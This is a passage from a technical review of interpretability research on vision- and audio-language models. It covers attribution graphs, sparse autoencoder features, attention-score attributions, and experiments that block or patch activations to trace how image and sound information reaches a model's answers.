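The signal may have little to do with how the model hallucinates. Token distance influenced the classifier most, and it depends directly on the length of the text. A path from the picture to the tenth word of an answer covers more positions than a path to the second word. If the researchers traced every token of an answer and all paths began in the prompt, ten extra tokens would raise the average distance by five, which is about the difference between the two groups.

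Correct answers could easily be longer than hallucinated ones in this dataset. A model asked about the colour of a hat that isn't in the picture may hallucinate and say "red", while a correct answer has to explain that nobody is wearing a hat. Damianos and colleagues don't report the lengths of the answers or questions.

Question type could have a similar effect. Suppose 70% of the hallucinated answers and 34% of the correct ones came from questions with a false premise. A classifier that recognised only false-premise questions would reach an AUC of 0.68 without detecting anything about the error itself. Damianos and colleagues don't break their 150 answers down by question type.

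A second classifier, trained only on answer length, question length and question type, would show how well these features alone predict hallucination. If adding the graph measures didn't improve its predictions, the graphs would have contributed nothing new. The model's output probabilities would be another useful baseline, since they take almost no extra computation.

A study of a text model made more of these comparisons. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) traced individual reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to find the wrong ones. They compared the classifier with ten methods that used output probabilities or internal activations.

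| Task | AUC from graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The graphs helped on all three tasks, but the classifier transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on word problems, lower than the best other method. A classifier trained on HaloQuest might likewise fail on ordinary questions about photographs.

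Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct an error. While working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced it to a highly active feature for multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is only one example, but it links a feature to an error, which group averages can't do. Damianos and colleagues plan interventions on hallucinations but haven't reported any.

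### Testing the graph itself

Removing a patch tests where the important information is in the picture, but not how it reaches the answer. Zeroing a patch changes every feature at that token at once, so a fall in the probability of "dog" is equally compatible with a graph that runs through fur features and one that runs through ear features.

An attribution graph can be used to make more specific predictions. For the hand with six fingers, turning off the feature that combines a hand with the number five should make "5" less likely, while turning off an equally active feature with no path to "5" should have little effect. To test this properly, researchers would record many such predictions in advance, then make the changes in the original Gemma 3 and allow its attention patterns to change in response.

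*DifFRACT* ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX. For each of 86 graphs, it turned off the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model, then compared the change in each of the other 29 with the influence the graph had assigned. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explained image features and 0.55 for those that explained text features. The first figure is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found for text in a similar test. The 86 graphs came from the paper's case studies, so randomly selected graphs might have lower correlations.

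A graph can have a good correlation and still be incomplete. In *DifFRACT*'s pruned graphs, features accounted for 84% of the input to text features but only 46% for image features, which received another 30% from error nodes. Graphs of Gemma 3 may have a similar gap.

The predictions also need to be compared with a baseline. Ameisen and colleagues compared influence scores with two simpler measures of a feature's importance, its activation and its direct edges. The influence scores predicted the effect of removing a feature much better than either.

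*DifFRACT* gives an example of a fair comparison between ways of choosing features. The goal was to stop FLUX from giving objects their usual colour, such as when a user asks for a white stop sign. Every method changed four features, and an annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. Features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of 240 pictures, compared with 76.7% for features chosen because they often fired together with the target. This difference was not statistically significant. The graph's advantage was that its features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of pictures compared with 21.7%.

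Ameisen and colleagues found that their local replacement model predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but that the errors grew over subsequent layers. This is a further difficulty for image tokens, because a feature on an image token in layer 5 may affect the answer only after many more layers. The test therefore has to check predictions about the final answer, not just the next layer.

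Such a test would need little compute. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes per graph, so 100 graphs would take about 33 hours on one H100 GPU. Each intervention would then require only one more run of the model.

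## How information moves from image tokens to text in LLaVA-style models

Only attention can carry information from an image token to a text token. Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can't show why the model attends to a red mug's tokens rather than those of a red book beside it.

One way to fill this gap is to explain the attention weights themselves in terms of features. Researchers have so far done this on text. Most work on image models has instead removed tokens, blocked attention or switched off whole heads to see how the model's answer changes.

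### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before it sets its attention weights. For a reading position $q$ and a position $k$ that it might read, the score is

$$s(q,k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two residual streams and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. An SAE can rewrite each residual stream as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

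$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms that involve a bias or an error},$$

where $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the reading position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the other position. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions, after "query" and "key", the usual names for the two sides. For the mug, a "question about a mug" feature on the last text token might combine with a "mug" feature on an image token to give a large positive term.

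The head then converts its scores into weights that sum to 1, so a score matters only in comparison with the others. With the usual scaling included in $s$, the ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{\text{weight}(k_1)}{\text{weight}(k_2)} = e^{\,s(q,k_1)-s(q,k_2)}.$$

Suppose the pair of mug features adds 2 to the score of the mug's token and nothing to the book's, while a general preference for image tokens adds 1.5 to both. The mug then gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as the book. The 1.5 draws attention away from the text but has no effect on the choice between mug and book. An analyst who looked only at the largest terms for the mug could easily overestimate its effect on that choice. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the terms that determine how attention is divided among tokens. For two image tokens, subtracting one token's list of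 terms from the other's would be a first step.

QK attributions also have to be linked to the graph, because a model has hundreds of heads and only some of them carry a given edge. In a transcoder graph, one edge can combine a huge number of routes. Gemma 3 12B has 16 heads per layer, so at each layer information can stay where it is or pass through any of 16 heads. Over ten layers, that gives $17^{10}$ combinations, or about 2 trillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The share of an edge that passes through head $h$ is then

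$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions, and $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The cost is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so those edges may hold only for the prompt in question.

The method explained the multiple-choice question that the original graphs could not. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 as the end of the Second World War because certain heads attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. When the researchers weakened this feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed. They couldn't fully work out how the feature arose, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

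Another of their tests gives a reason for caution when switching off heads. To stop Claude from repeating a name, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops reading a token, a later head reads it instead.

All of these case studies use text. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published QK attributions for image tokens. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* examined which sparse features produce an attention score in a text model. But Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their 2026 library and list attention attribution as future work.

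A small trial on images looks possible with existing dictionaries. Building a whole graph requires an SAE at every layer, but explaining one head requires only an SAE for the residual stream it reads. *Line of Sight* trained SAEs on image and text tokens at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, so researchers could examine the heads that read from those layers. These SAEs have only about five active features per token, though, so much of each attention score might end up in the error terms. Denser dictionaries would instead produce too many feature pairs. With 50 active features per token, one head reading 256 image tokens from one text position would have 640,000 pairs.

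Sparser attention would shorten these lists. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained GPT-2, a small text model, so that its heads attended to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features then took 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the extra training changes the model, so using this method on a LLaVA-style model may not explain how the original model processes images.

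### Removing an object from LLaVA's tokens

In early causal experiments, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) investigated where LLaVA-1.5 keeps the information about an object, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. CLIP's layers could have spread it over all 576 image tokens, or collected it in the few unusually large tokens that seem to describe the whole scene.

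They chose photographs with one small object of a given kind, covering about 2–4% of the picture. They kept a photograph only if the model recognised the object but no longer did once noise covered its pixels. This ruled out cases where the model could guess the object from the background. They then replaced selected image tokens with the average image token from 50,000 other pictures. An average token carries no information about the object, and its size is more normal than that of a vector of zeros.

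The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong. In the three tests, the model described the picture, said whether the object was there, or answered a question such as "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest-ranked by gradients (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
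| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Most of the information was therefore close to the object, but a good deal had spread to nearby tokens. Replacing the object's own tokens left most answers correct. An analyst who looks for a "mug" feature only inside the mug's outline could miss some of the tokens the model uses.

The results for the unusually large tokens are less conclusive, because there were only about three per picture and the tests all concerned one small object. Those tokens could still matter for questions about the whole scene. The strongest feature in a picture need not be the one the model needs to name a small object, which may also explain why Kravets and colleagues often found CLIP's strongest features outside the right object.

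The first two columns seem to come from far fewer pictures than the 4,318 that Neo and colleagues collected. Apart from the random baseline, every figure for LLaVA-1.5 in those tests is a multiple of 1/39 (71.79%, for example, is 28 out of 39), which would be very unlikely in a large sample. The same yes-or-no test on a related model, LLaVA-Phi, must have used several hundred pictures, since one of its figures is 0.20%. The gap was wider for LLaVA-Phi, where replacing the object tokens and their neighbours made 86% of the answers wrong, compared with 27% for the tokens chosen by gradients.

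Neo and colleagues also mapped the image tokens to the output vocabulary. In 170 pictures with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the name of its class at the best layer, typically around layer 26. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was only 6.5%. These figures count only exact class names, so they miss tokens that decoded to more specific words, such as "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") on a patterned sweater. However, choosing the best layer separately for each picture raises the score.

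Later work suggests that a poor match can come from the decoding method. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that many late-layer image tokens decode to commas, articles and prepositions. After a direction common to text was removed, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". Comparing image tokens with text vectors from inside the model, as Krojer and colleagues did, has a similar advantage over comparing them with the output vocabulary. But none of these methods shows whether the model uses the decoded word, so they can help label a token but can't replace an intervention.

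### Straight to the answer or through the question

Information about the mug could go straight from an image token to the last token, where the model produces its answer. It could also go first to a word in the question, such as "mug", and then to the last token. Experimenters can test each route separately by blocking attention along it, which means setting the chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that their weights become zero.

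Neo and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5 with 100 pictures and questions. Their results are relative to normal performance, which counts as 1.

| Blocked route to the last token | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| From all other image tokens | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

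Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information about the object directly in the middle to late layers. This direct route is only part of the explanation, because blocking it in every layer still left performance at 0.67. Most of the information the model needed must have been able to arrive another way, through the words of the question or through other image tokens. Earlier work had suggested that LLaVA collects a summary in the last row of image tokens, but the model did not depend on that row, since blocking attention from the other image tokens to it changed nothing.

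*What's in the Image?* (2024) examined the route through the question more directly by blocking attention to the image tokens from the question tokens, the generated tokens, or both. If the model can still describe the picture when the generated tokens can't attend to the image tokens, the information must have reached them through the question. The middle layers again mattered most.

A recent study of Qwen3-VL-8B also points to the question tokens. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked heads by how much attention they paid to the relevant part of a picture. They measured this attention separately from the last prompt token, the question tokens and the answer tokens, and took the top 100 heads from each ranking. They then blocked all attention from those heads to the image and asked the model four-way questions about what a photograph showed.

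When the model handled a request such as "Find the truck," the heads that mattered most were those that attended from the question tokens to the image. Masking them lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, whereas masking random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Kadir and Sonntag also chose sets of heads by their attention from the last token, but masking any of these sets lowered the probability no more than masking random sets did. A head can therefore attend strongly to the right part of the image just before the answer without that attention being necessary for the answer.

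An attribution graph should contain both routes. The direct one would appear as edges from image features to the last token, and the indirect one as edges from image features to features on the question's words, and from those to the answer. Blocking attention measures how much the real model depends on each route, including any effects on later attention. It can't show what information moved along the route, because the mug's colour, its shape and the fact that it is a mug all pass through the same connection.

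### Separate circuits for the same task

If text and images use the same features, they might also use the same parts of the model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this on three adapter-based models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote five tasks in matching text and image versions: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, for example, the model got either a list of words or a picture of the same objects, followed by the same question.

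For each version, they looked for a circuit, which here means a small set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at particular positions that is enough to do the task. They paired each prompt with another that had a different answer and estimated the importance of a component $u$ as

$$E(u) = \Big|\,(a'_u - a_u)\cdot \overline{\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a_u}}\,\Big|.$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and LD is the logit of the right answer minus that of the other answer. The bar stands for an average over five steps between the two inputs. The product estimates how much LD would change after copying in the component's activation from the other prompt.

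They then kept the most important components, gave all the others their activations from the other prompt, and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}.$$

If LD is 5 in the full model, −5 with every component replaced, and 3 with only the circuit intact, then $F$ is 8/10, or 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with $F$ above 0.8. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which occupy more positions.

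The two circuits had little in common. The researchers divided the number of shared components by the number in either circuit, then adjusted the result so that random circuits would score 0% and identical ones 100%. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token. Gemma 3's language model learned from images during pretraining, so separate circuits don't arise only from attaching an encoder to a finished text model.

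Some of this separation could come from how the researchers chose the components. If several heads can do the same job, small differences in their estimated importance may put one head in the text circuit and another in the image circuit. The overlap between circuits from two halves of the same text task would show how close to 1 a score can realistically get.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the different components served the same function. They replaced the components at the question positions in a text task's circuit with those from the image circuit, did the reverse, and measured $F$ each time. Swapping components at the question or the last token changed $F$ little, but swapping those that processed the picture or list lowered it to the level of random components. This last swap was a rougher test because no word in a list corresponds to a particular image token, so the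 researchers had to ignore positions and treat each component as active at all of them.

### What separate circuits mean for shared features

Text and image circuits can do the same job with different attention heads because each head's $W_{QK}$ matrix determines which tokens it reads, while a separate matrix determines what it copies from them. A head that attends to the word "red" may not attend to a red image patch, since the two tokens have different vectors, but another head may. If both heads write in the same "red" direction at the last token, later layers receive the same information even though the two circuits share no heads.

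MLP neurons can differ in the same way, because a feature is a direction that many combinations of neurons can produce. Two circuits could therefore share a "red" feature without sharing any neurons. The 12% and 38% overlaps are not evidence against the joint feature for Mars that Yang and colleagues found in Gemma 3.

Two circuits can also share a component but no feature. For example, one head might copy "red" from a word and a texture from an image token. Exchanging components successfully doesn't prove that the features match either. When Nikankin and colleagues put the image circuit's components into the text circuit, those components still ran on the text prompt, so the result shows that they can do the text task. They might use a "red" feature on text and a different one, such as "red surface", on pictures, as long as both lead to the word "red".

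Researchers need to test features directly to show that images and text share them. For example, they could ask the model for the colour of a red mug, using a description in one prompt and a photograph in another. They would find the "red" feature at the last token in both prompts and replace it with the "blue" feature from a text prompt about a blue mug. If the answer changes to "blue" as easily for the photograph as for the description, the later layers probably use the same features for both. Making the same replacement at the mug's image tokens would show whether image and text already share features before attention moves the colour to the text.

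Nikankin and colleagues compared the vectors of image tokens with those of matching text at the same layer. Similarity rose with depth, but mainly after the model had already moved information from the image tokens to the question tokens. Venhoff and colleagues saw a similarly late match with text features.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether this delay hurts the model by running each image prompt twice. They recorded the image tokens' activations in a later layer, or a window of three or five layers, and copied them into earlier layers on the second run. This made the more text-like vectors available to the question tokens from the start. With the best choice of layers for each case, accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text.

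The copied vectors had also passed through extra layers of computation, which might itself improve accuracy. As a control, the researchers copied vectors in the same way for text prompts, and in roughly 79% of cases accuracy rose less than it had for images. This comparison is slightly biased towards their explanation, because the models already did better on text and had less room to improve. Most of the gap between image and text accuracy remained, so the late match is probably only one of its causes.

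### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

When a picture conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, the two sources are easier to trace because each leads to a different word. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, both LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B preferred "moon". With it, they usually preferred "sun". Across more than 430 examples per model, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the ordinary answer in only 27% of cases when shown the picture. The paper reports two different figures for Gemma 3, 24% and 18%.

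The researchers projected each head's output at the last token onto the output vocabulary to see which of the two words it favoured. They picked the 20 heads that most favoured the ordinary word and the 20 that most favoured the word from the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the word from the picture placed about 60% of their attention on image tokens, compared with about 28% for the other group and 22% for the average head. Overall, attention layers tended to favour the picture, while MLPs tended to favour stored knowledge.

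This division matters for transcoder graphs because transcoders replace only the MLPs. In the wolf example, a graph might show in detail how "wolf" and "howling" lead to "moon", since MLP features produce much of that association. The part of the graph for "sun" could consist mainly of a few edges from image tokens to the output, with frozen attention weights determining their strength.

At the last token, Ortu and colleagues reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the other heads' attention to the text. LLaVA-NeXT then favoured the ordinary answer in up to 74% of cases, and Gemma 3 in up to 83%. The opposite change lowered the figure for LLaVA-NeXT to 16%. Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image didn't affect accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an ordinary photograph. These heads therefore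 seem to matter for conflicts between the picture and the ordinary answer, but not for seeing in general.

These heads also helped locate the contradiction. For 20 pictures, the researchers outlined the unusual object and compared attention inside the outline with attention in the background. In Gemma 3, the median ratio was 4.41 for the picture-favouring heads, 1.74 for a gradient method and 0.92 for random heads. In LLaVA-NeXT, zeroing the image tokens that these heads attended to most restored the ordinary answer more often than zeroing those with the largest gradients.

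The main weakness is the control for the change in attention. Ortu and colleagues applied the same change to 100 randomly drawn heads and saw little effect, but the heads they had selected were concentrated in the last layers. Kadir and Sonntag's experiments show why random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, and why one draw is too few. They forced sets of heads to look at one part of a picture and measured how far the answer followed, on a scale from −1 to 1. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets did reliably better than random sets from the same layers. Kadir and Sonntag selected heads by attention and used a much stronger intervention, so their result doesn't overturn Ortu and colleagues' finding. But it does show that successfully changing the answer is weak evidence that the chosen heads are special.

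Lietzow and colleagues followed up this work by testing five models from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. The models mostly got the first question right, but they got the second right in only 18–56% of cases because they tended to give the colour in the picture.

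The researchers then took the examples where a model answered both questions correctly, copied activations from one run into the other, and identified 2.5–4.8% of the heads as important. Switching off the heads that promoted the intended answer changed 68–96% of the answers from stored knowledge but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers from the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it.

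The two questions differ in wording, so some of these heads may respond to the word "usually" rather than to the conflict itself. When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture instead, they found a strongly overlapping set of heads. But switching off that set changed up to 40.6% of the answers based on the picture, so the default looks less secure than it does in the main result.

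The finding also doesn't explain why Gemma 3 gave the usual answer of five fingers for a six-fingered hand, even though the question asked about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues left out examples in which a model couldn't report what the image showed, and a blue strawberry is much easier to see than an extra finger.

Their comparison of models also shows when frozen attention is a serious problem for a graph. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the important heads moved attention from the image to the text when the question was about stored knowledge. Graphs for the two questions would contain different attention weights but no explanation for the difference. PaliGemma's heads kept attending to the image, but the content of the tokens they attended to changed. A feature graph is much more likely to show that change, because it would appear as different active features.

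### Testing an edge with both methods

Token-level attribution can narrow down where to look. *Tracing the Evidence* scores how well the information attention brings from one token matches the change at another. It first subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each image token's contribution, and does the same for text. Otherwise, features shared by all image tokens could hide what distinguishes the mug from the book.

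For the mug, a fuller test would start with an edge from a "red" feature on an image token to the end of the question. Researchers would identify the heads that carry the edge and use QK attributions to find the features that made those heads attend to the mug. They would then weaken the "mug" feature only where the heads compute their attention scores, leaving the information they copy unchanged. Kamath and colleagues have already made this kind of change on text.

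If the explanation is right, the heads should attend less to the mug and the model should become less likely to say "red", even though the mug's tokens still contain the colour. Weakening other, equally active features on the same token should have less effect. If the picture also contains a blue book, the heads might attend to the book instead, and the answer might change to "blue". The experiment should let the rest of the model's attention change in response, because other heads may take over. Kadir and Sonntag's results suggest that the comparison should also include many random sets of heads from the same layers.

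Tools for much of this already exist. Lietzow and colleagues used NNsight to read and change activations in all five of their models, and Spectra (2026) is a newer interpretability library. But there is still no set of dictionaries that covers image tokens well in the residual stream of every layer, since Yang and colleagues' transcoders cover only the MLPs.

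## Tracing audio tokens

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a transcoder attribution graph for a language model that takes in sound. The closest examples are the graphs that Yang and colleagues drew for pictures in Gemma 3 and those in *DifFRACT* for an image generator. Audio researchers have so far worked on the parts separately. Some have trained SAEs on speech and other sounds, while others have patched activations or removed components to find out how a sound affects the answer.

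Suppose a model represents sound as 25 tokens a second and receives a ten-second recording, or 250 tokens. The speaker talks about moving away from Dallas, and a typed question asks for the capital of the state that city is in. If the word "Dallas" lasts from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, it occupies 13 tokens (130 to 142, counting from 0), whereas a typed "Dallas" can occupy just one. Each of the 13 may also carry information about the speaker's voice, mood and surroundings.

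### Two kinds of audio token

Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral receive sound as continuous vectors from an encoder and an adapter, much as Gemma 3 receives images. As Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) note in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, some other models never put sound into the token sequence. They add attention layers that give the text positions access to the encoder's output. A graph of such a model would have no features at audio positions, and sound would enter the graph separately at each added layer.

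The alternative is to turn sound into discrete codes. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, which uses the speech encoder HuBERT to convert a recording into codes from a fixed list. A version of Llama 2 then processes these codes and text in one sequence, with a marker before each stretch to show whether it is speech or text. CosyVoice3 generates speech from text. Its language model takes text and generates 25 codes for each second of speech, and further networks turn these codes into a waveform.

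Discrete codes make the inputs at the bottom of an attribution graph easier to interpret. If position 135 holds code 212, for example, an analyst can collect other recordings that contain code 212 and listen for what they share, which isn't possible with continuous vectors. But a code has no written form to indicate what it represents, and the same code may represent different sounds because HuBERT is itself a transformer that uses the surrounding sound as context.

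Speech output takes more work to trace because each output token needs its own attribution graph. If the spoken word "Austin" lasts half a second, the model outputs 12 or 13 tokens for it at this rate.

### What speech encoders pass on

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Although the SAEs were trained on encoders rather than language models, their features show what kind of information an audio token could carry.

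The team first checked whether the features were stable, since a feature that appears in only one training run is a poor basis for a graph. They retrained each SAE from a different random initialization and compared when the features fired. They counted two features from different runs as a match if the number of moments when both were active, divided by the number when at least one was, passed a threshold. They report that more than half of the features had a match, though in HuBERT this holds only for the later layers.

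| HuBERT layer | Features with a match in the second run | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

The counts come from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. A feature for guitars would rarely fire on these recordings and so would be hard to match, which may make the dictionaries look less stable than they are. Between HuBERT and Whisper, at most 180 features matched at any of these layers, so labels for one encoder's features can't simply be reused for the other's.

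Single features picked out laughter in both encoders, and two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer marked the beginning and end of speech. Phonetic content was spread across more features. To erase the spoken letter "A" from recordings of people reading the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, whereas removing tens of features can be enough to erase a concept in text models. Other vowels stayed recognisable until the researchers had removed more than 27% of the dictionary, so the features separate the vowels to some extent.

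If the language model's features for "Dallas" were as scattered as the encoder's features for "A", pruning an attribution graph could remove hundreds of nodes that are individually weak but matter together.

Aparin and colleagues also gave features phoneme labels and counted a moment of speech as correctly identified if any active feature had the right label. Accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This test is lenient because English has only about 40 phonemes and dozens of features are active at once, so a fair number of moments could pass by luck.

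The steering experiment is better evidence that the features affect Whisper's output. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Shifting 100 features reduced the rate of these false detections from 37% to 11%, averaged over three collections of non-speech sounds, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the shift raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

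### Text features and speech features in one model

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained SAEs inside the language model of Qwen2-Audio, on the residual stream after layers 5, 16 and 26. To label a feature, they ranked whole clips by

$$r = \mu \cdot c,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation over the clip and $c$ is the share of tokens on which it fires. They reasoned that a single audio token is often too short to contain a recognisable sound, so a high peak on its own says little.

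The score works better for long sounds than for short ones. Suppose a feature has an activation of 50 on ten of our 250 tokens and zero elsewhere. Its average activation is 2 and its coverage is 0.04, so $r$ is 0.08. In another clip, the same feature has an activation of about 2 on 200 tokens, which gives an average of 1.6, a coverage of 0.8 and an $r$ of 1.28. The second clip ranks far higher, although the first contains whatever the feature responds to most strongly. This ranking makes sense for a feature that responds to steady rain, but a feature for a door slam or the consonant /k/ could easily get the wrong label.

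On a test collection of everyday sounds, the combined score still gave better labels than average activation alone, with an F1 score of 0.60 against 0.42. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts rated the automatic names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names given to the model's raw activations. The team had already narrowed the dictionary to the 5,000 features whose clips were most alike, so the ratings don't describe a typical feature. Steering the model by raising features linked to happiness changed its answer to "happy" for 75% of neutral recordings, but steering from happy to angry succeeded in only 47% of cases.

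AR&D looked only at audio. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) examined text and speech positions together in CosyVoice3. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features, 50 active per token, on about 250 million tokens. They then took the 20 positions where each feature fired most strongly and classified the feature as audio if at least 80% of them were speech tokens, text if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise.

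| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 (last) | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

Mixed features peaked at 47.3% in layer 12 and nearly disappeared by layer 20. In image models, however, shared features seem to become more common with depth. The tasks may explain the difference, because CosyVoice3 has to output speech codes and its late layers prepare the next one.

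Many of the mixed features in the early and middle layers probably don't represent shared concepts, although Koriagin and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model fuses text and speech. A feature can be mixed because it responds to unrelated things in text and speech. At layer 0, 42.6% of features already fire on both, even though no attention layer has yet connected the speech to the text and a 40-millisecond code has little in common with a written word.

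The labels support this suspicion. Koriagin and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label each feature from its five strongest examples, which were text passages for text features, one-second clips for audio features, and both for mixed features. Gemini then had to use the label to tell weaker examples of the feature from examples of other features. At layer 20, its AUC was 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for audio features and 0.56 for mixed features, the last barely better than guessing. A few mixed features were convincing, such as one for the word "middle" in both writing and speech. Since the same model wrote and scored the labels, human listeners might judge them less favourably.

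The last row of the table may be an artefact. Koriagin and colleagues found that the recorded sequences at layer 23 were much shorter than at earlier layers and were mostly text. They suggest that the model returns to a text-like representation before its output. But a transformer doesn't drop positions between layers, so the shorter sequences more likely result from how the activations were recorded.

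Their measurements of reconstruction quality are more careful than those for Gemma 3. They scored text and speech tokens separately, each against its own average, so the difference between the two groups couldn't inflate the scores. The SAEs explained 97–99% of the variance in the first layers and 82% at layer 20, where the score for speech tokens was 8 percentage points lower than for text. An audio attribution graph might therefore have its largest error nodes in the late layers, whereas Gemma 3's reconstructions look worst in the early layers.

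Koriagin and colleagues then changed individual features at layer 20 while the model was generating speech, using 40 voices and ten texts. At least three features had the effects their labels describe. One raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79. Another moved the estimated probability that the speaker was male from 0.63 to either 0.06 or 0.94, depending on the direction of the change. A third lengthened the speech from about 4 seconds to 10.6 or shortened it to 2.8 without changing the words.

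### How sound reaches the answer

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) measured how early the sound reaches the text tokens in five models: two from the DeSTA family, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. The models had to name an animal, or the speaker's emotion, gender or language. The researchers ran each question once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. They then copied the activations of all the text tokens at one layer from the first run into the second, and computed the recovery rate

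$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silence}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{silence}}}.$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the recording, 0.3 with silence and 0.6 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.5. The audio tokens still encode silence in the patched run, so later layers can't get any more information about the recording from them. The recovery rate at a layer therefore measures how much of the needed information has reached the text tokens by that layer.

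In the DeSTA models it rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In the two Qwen models it stayed near zero until about layer 18 and then climbed steeply. Voxtral reached its maximum earliest, at least for emotion and gender. So the edges from sound to text in a graph of the Dallas recording might be in quite different layers, depending on the model.

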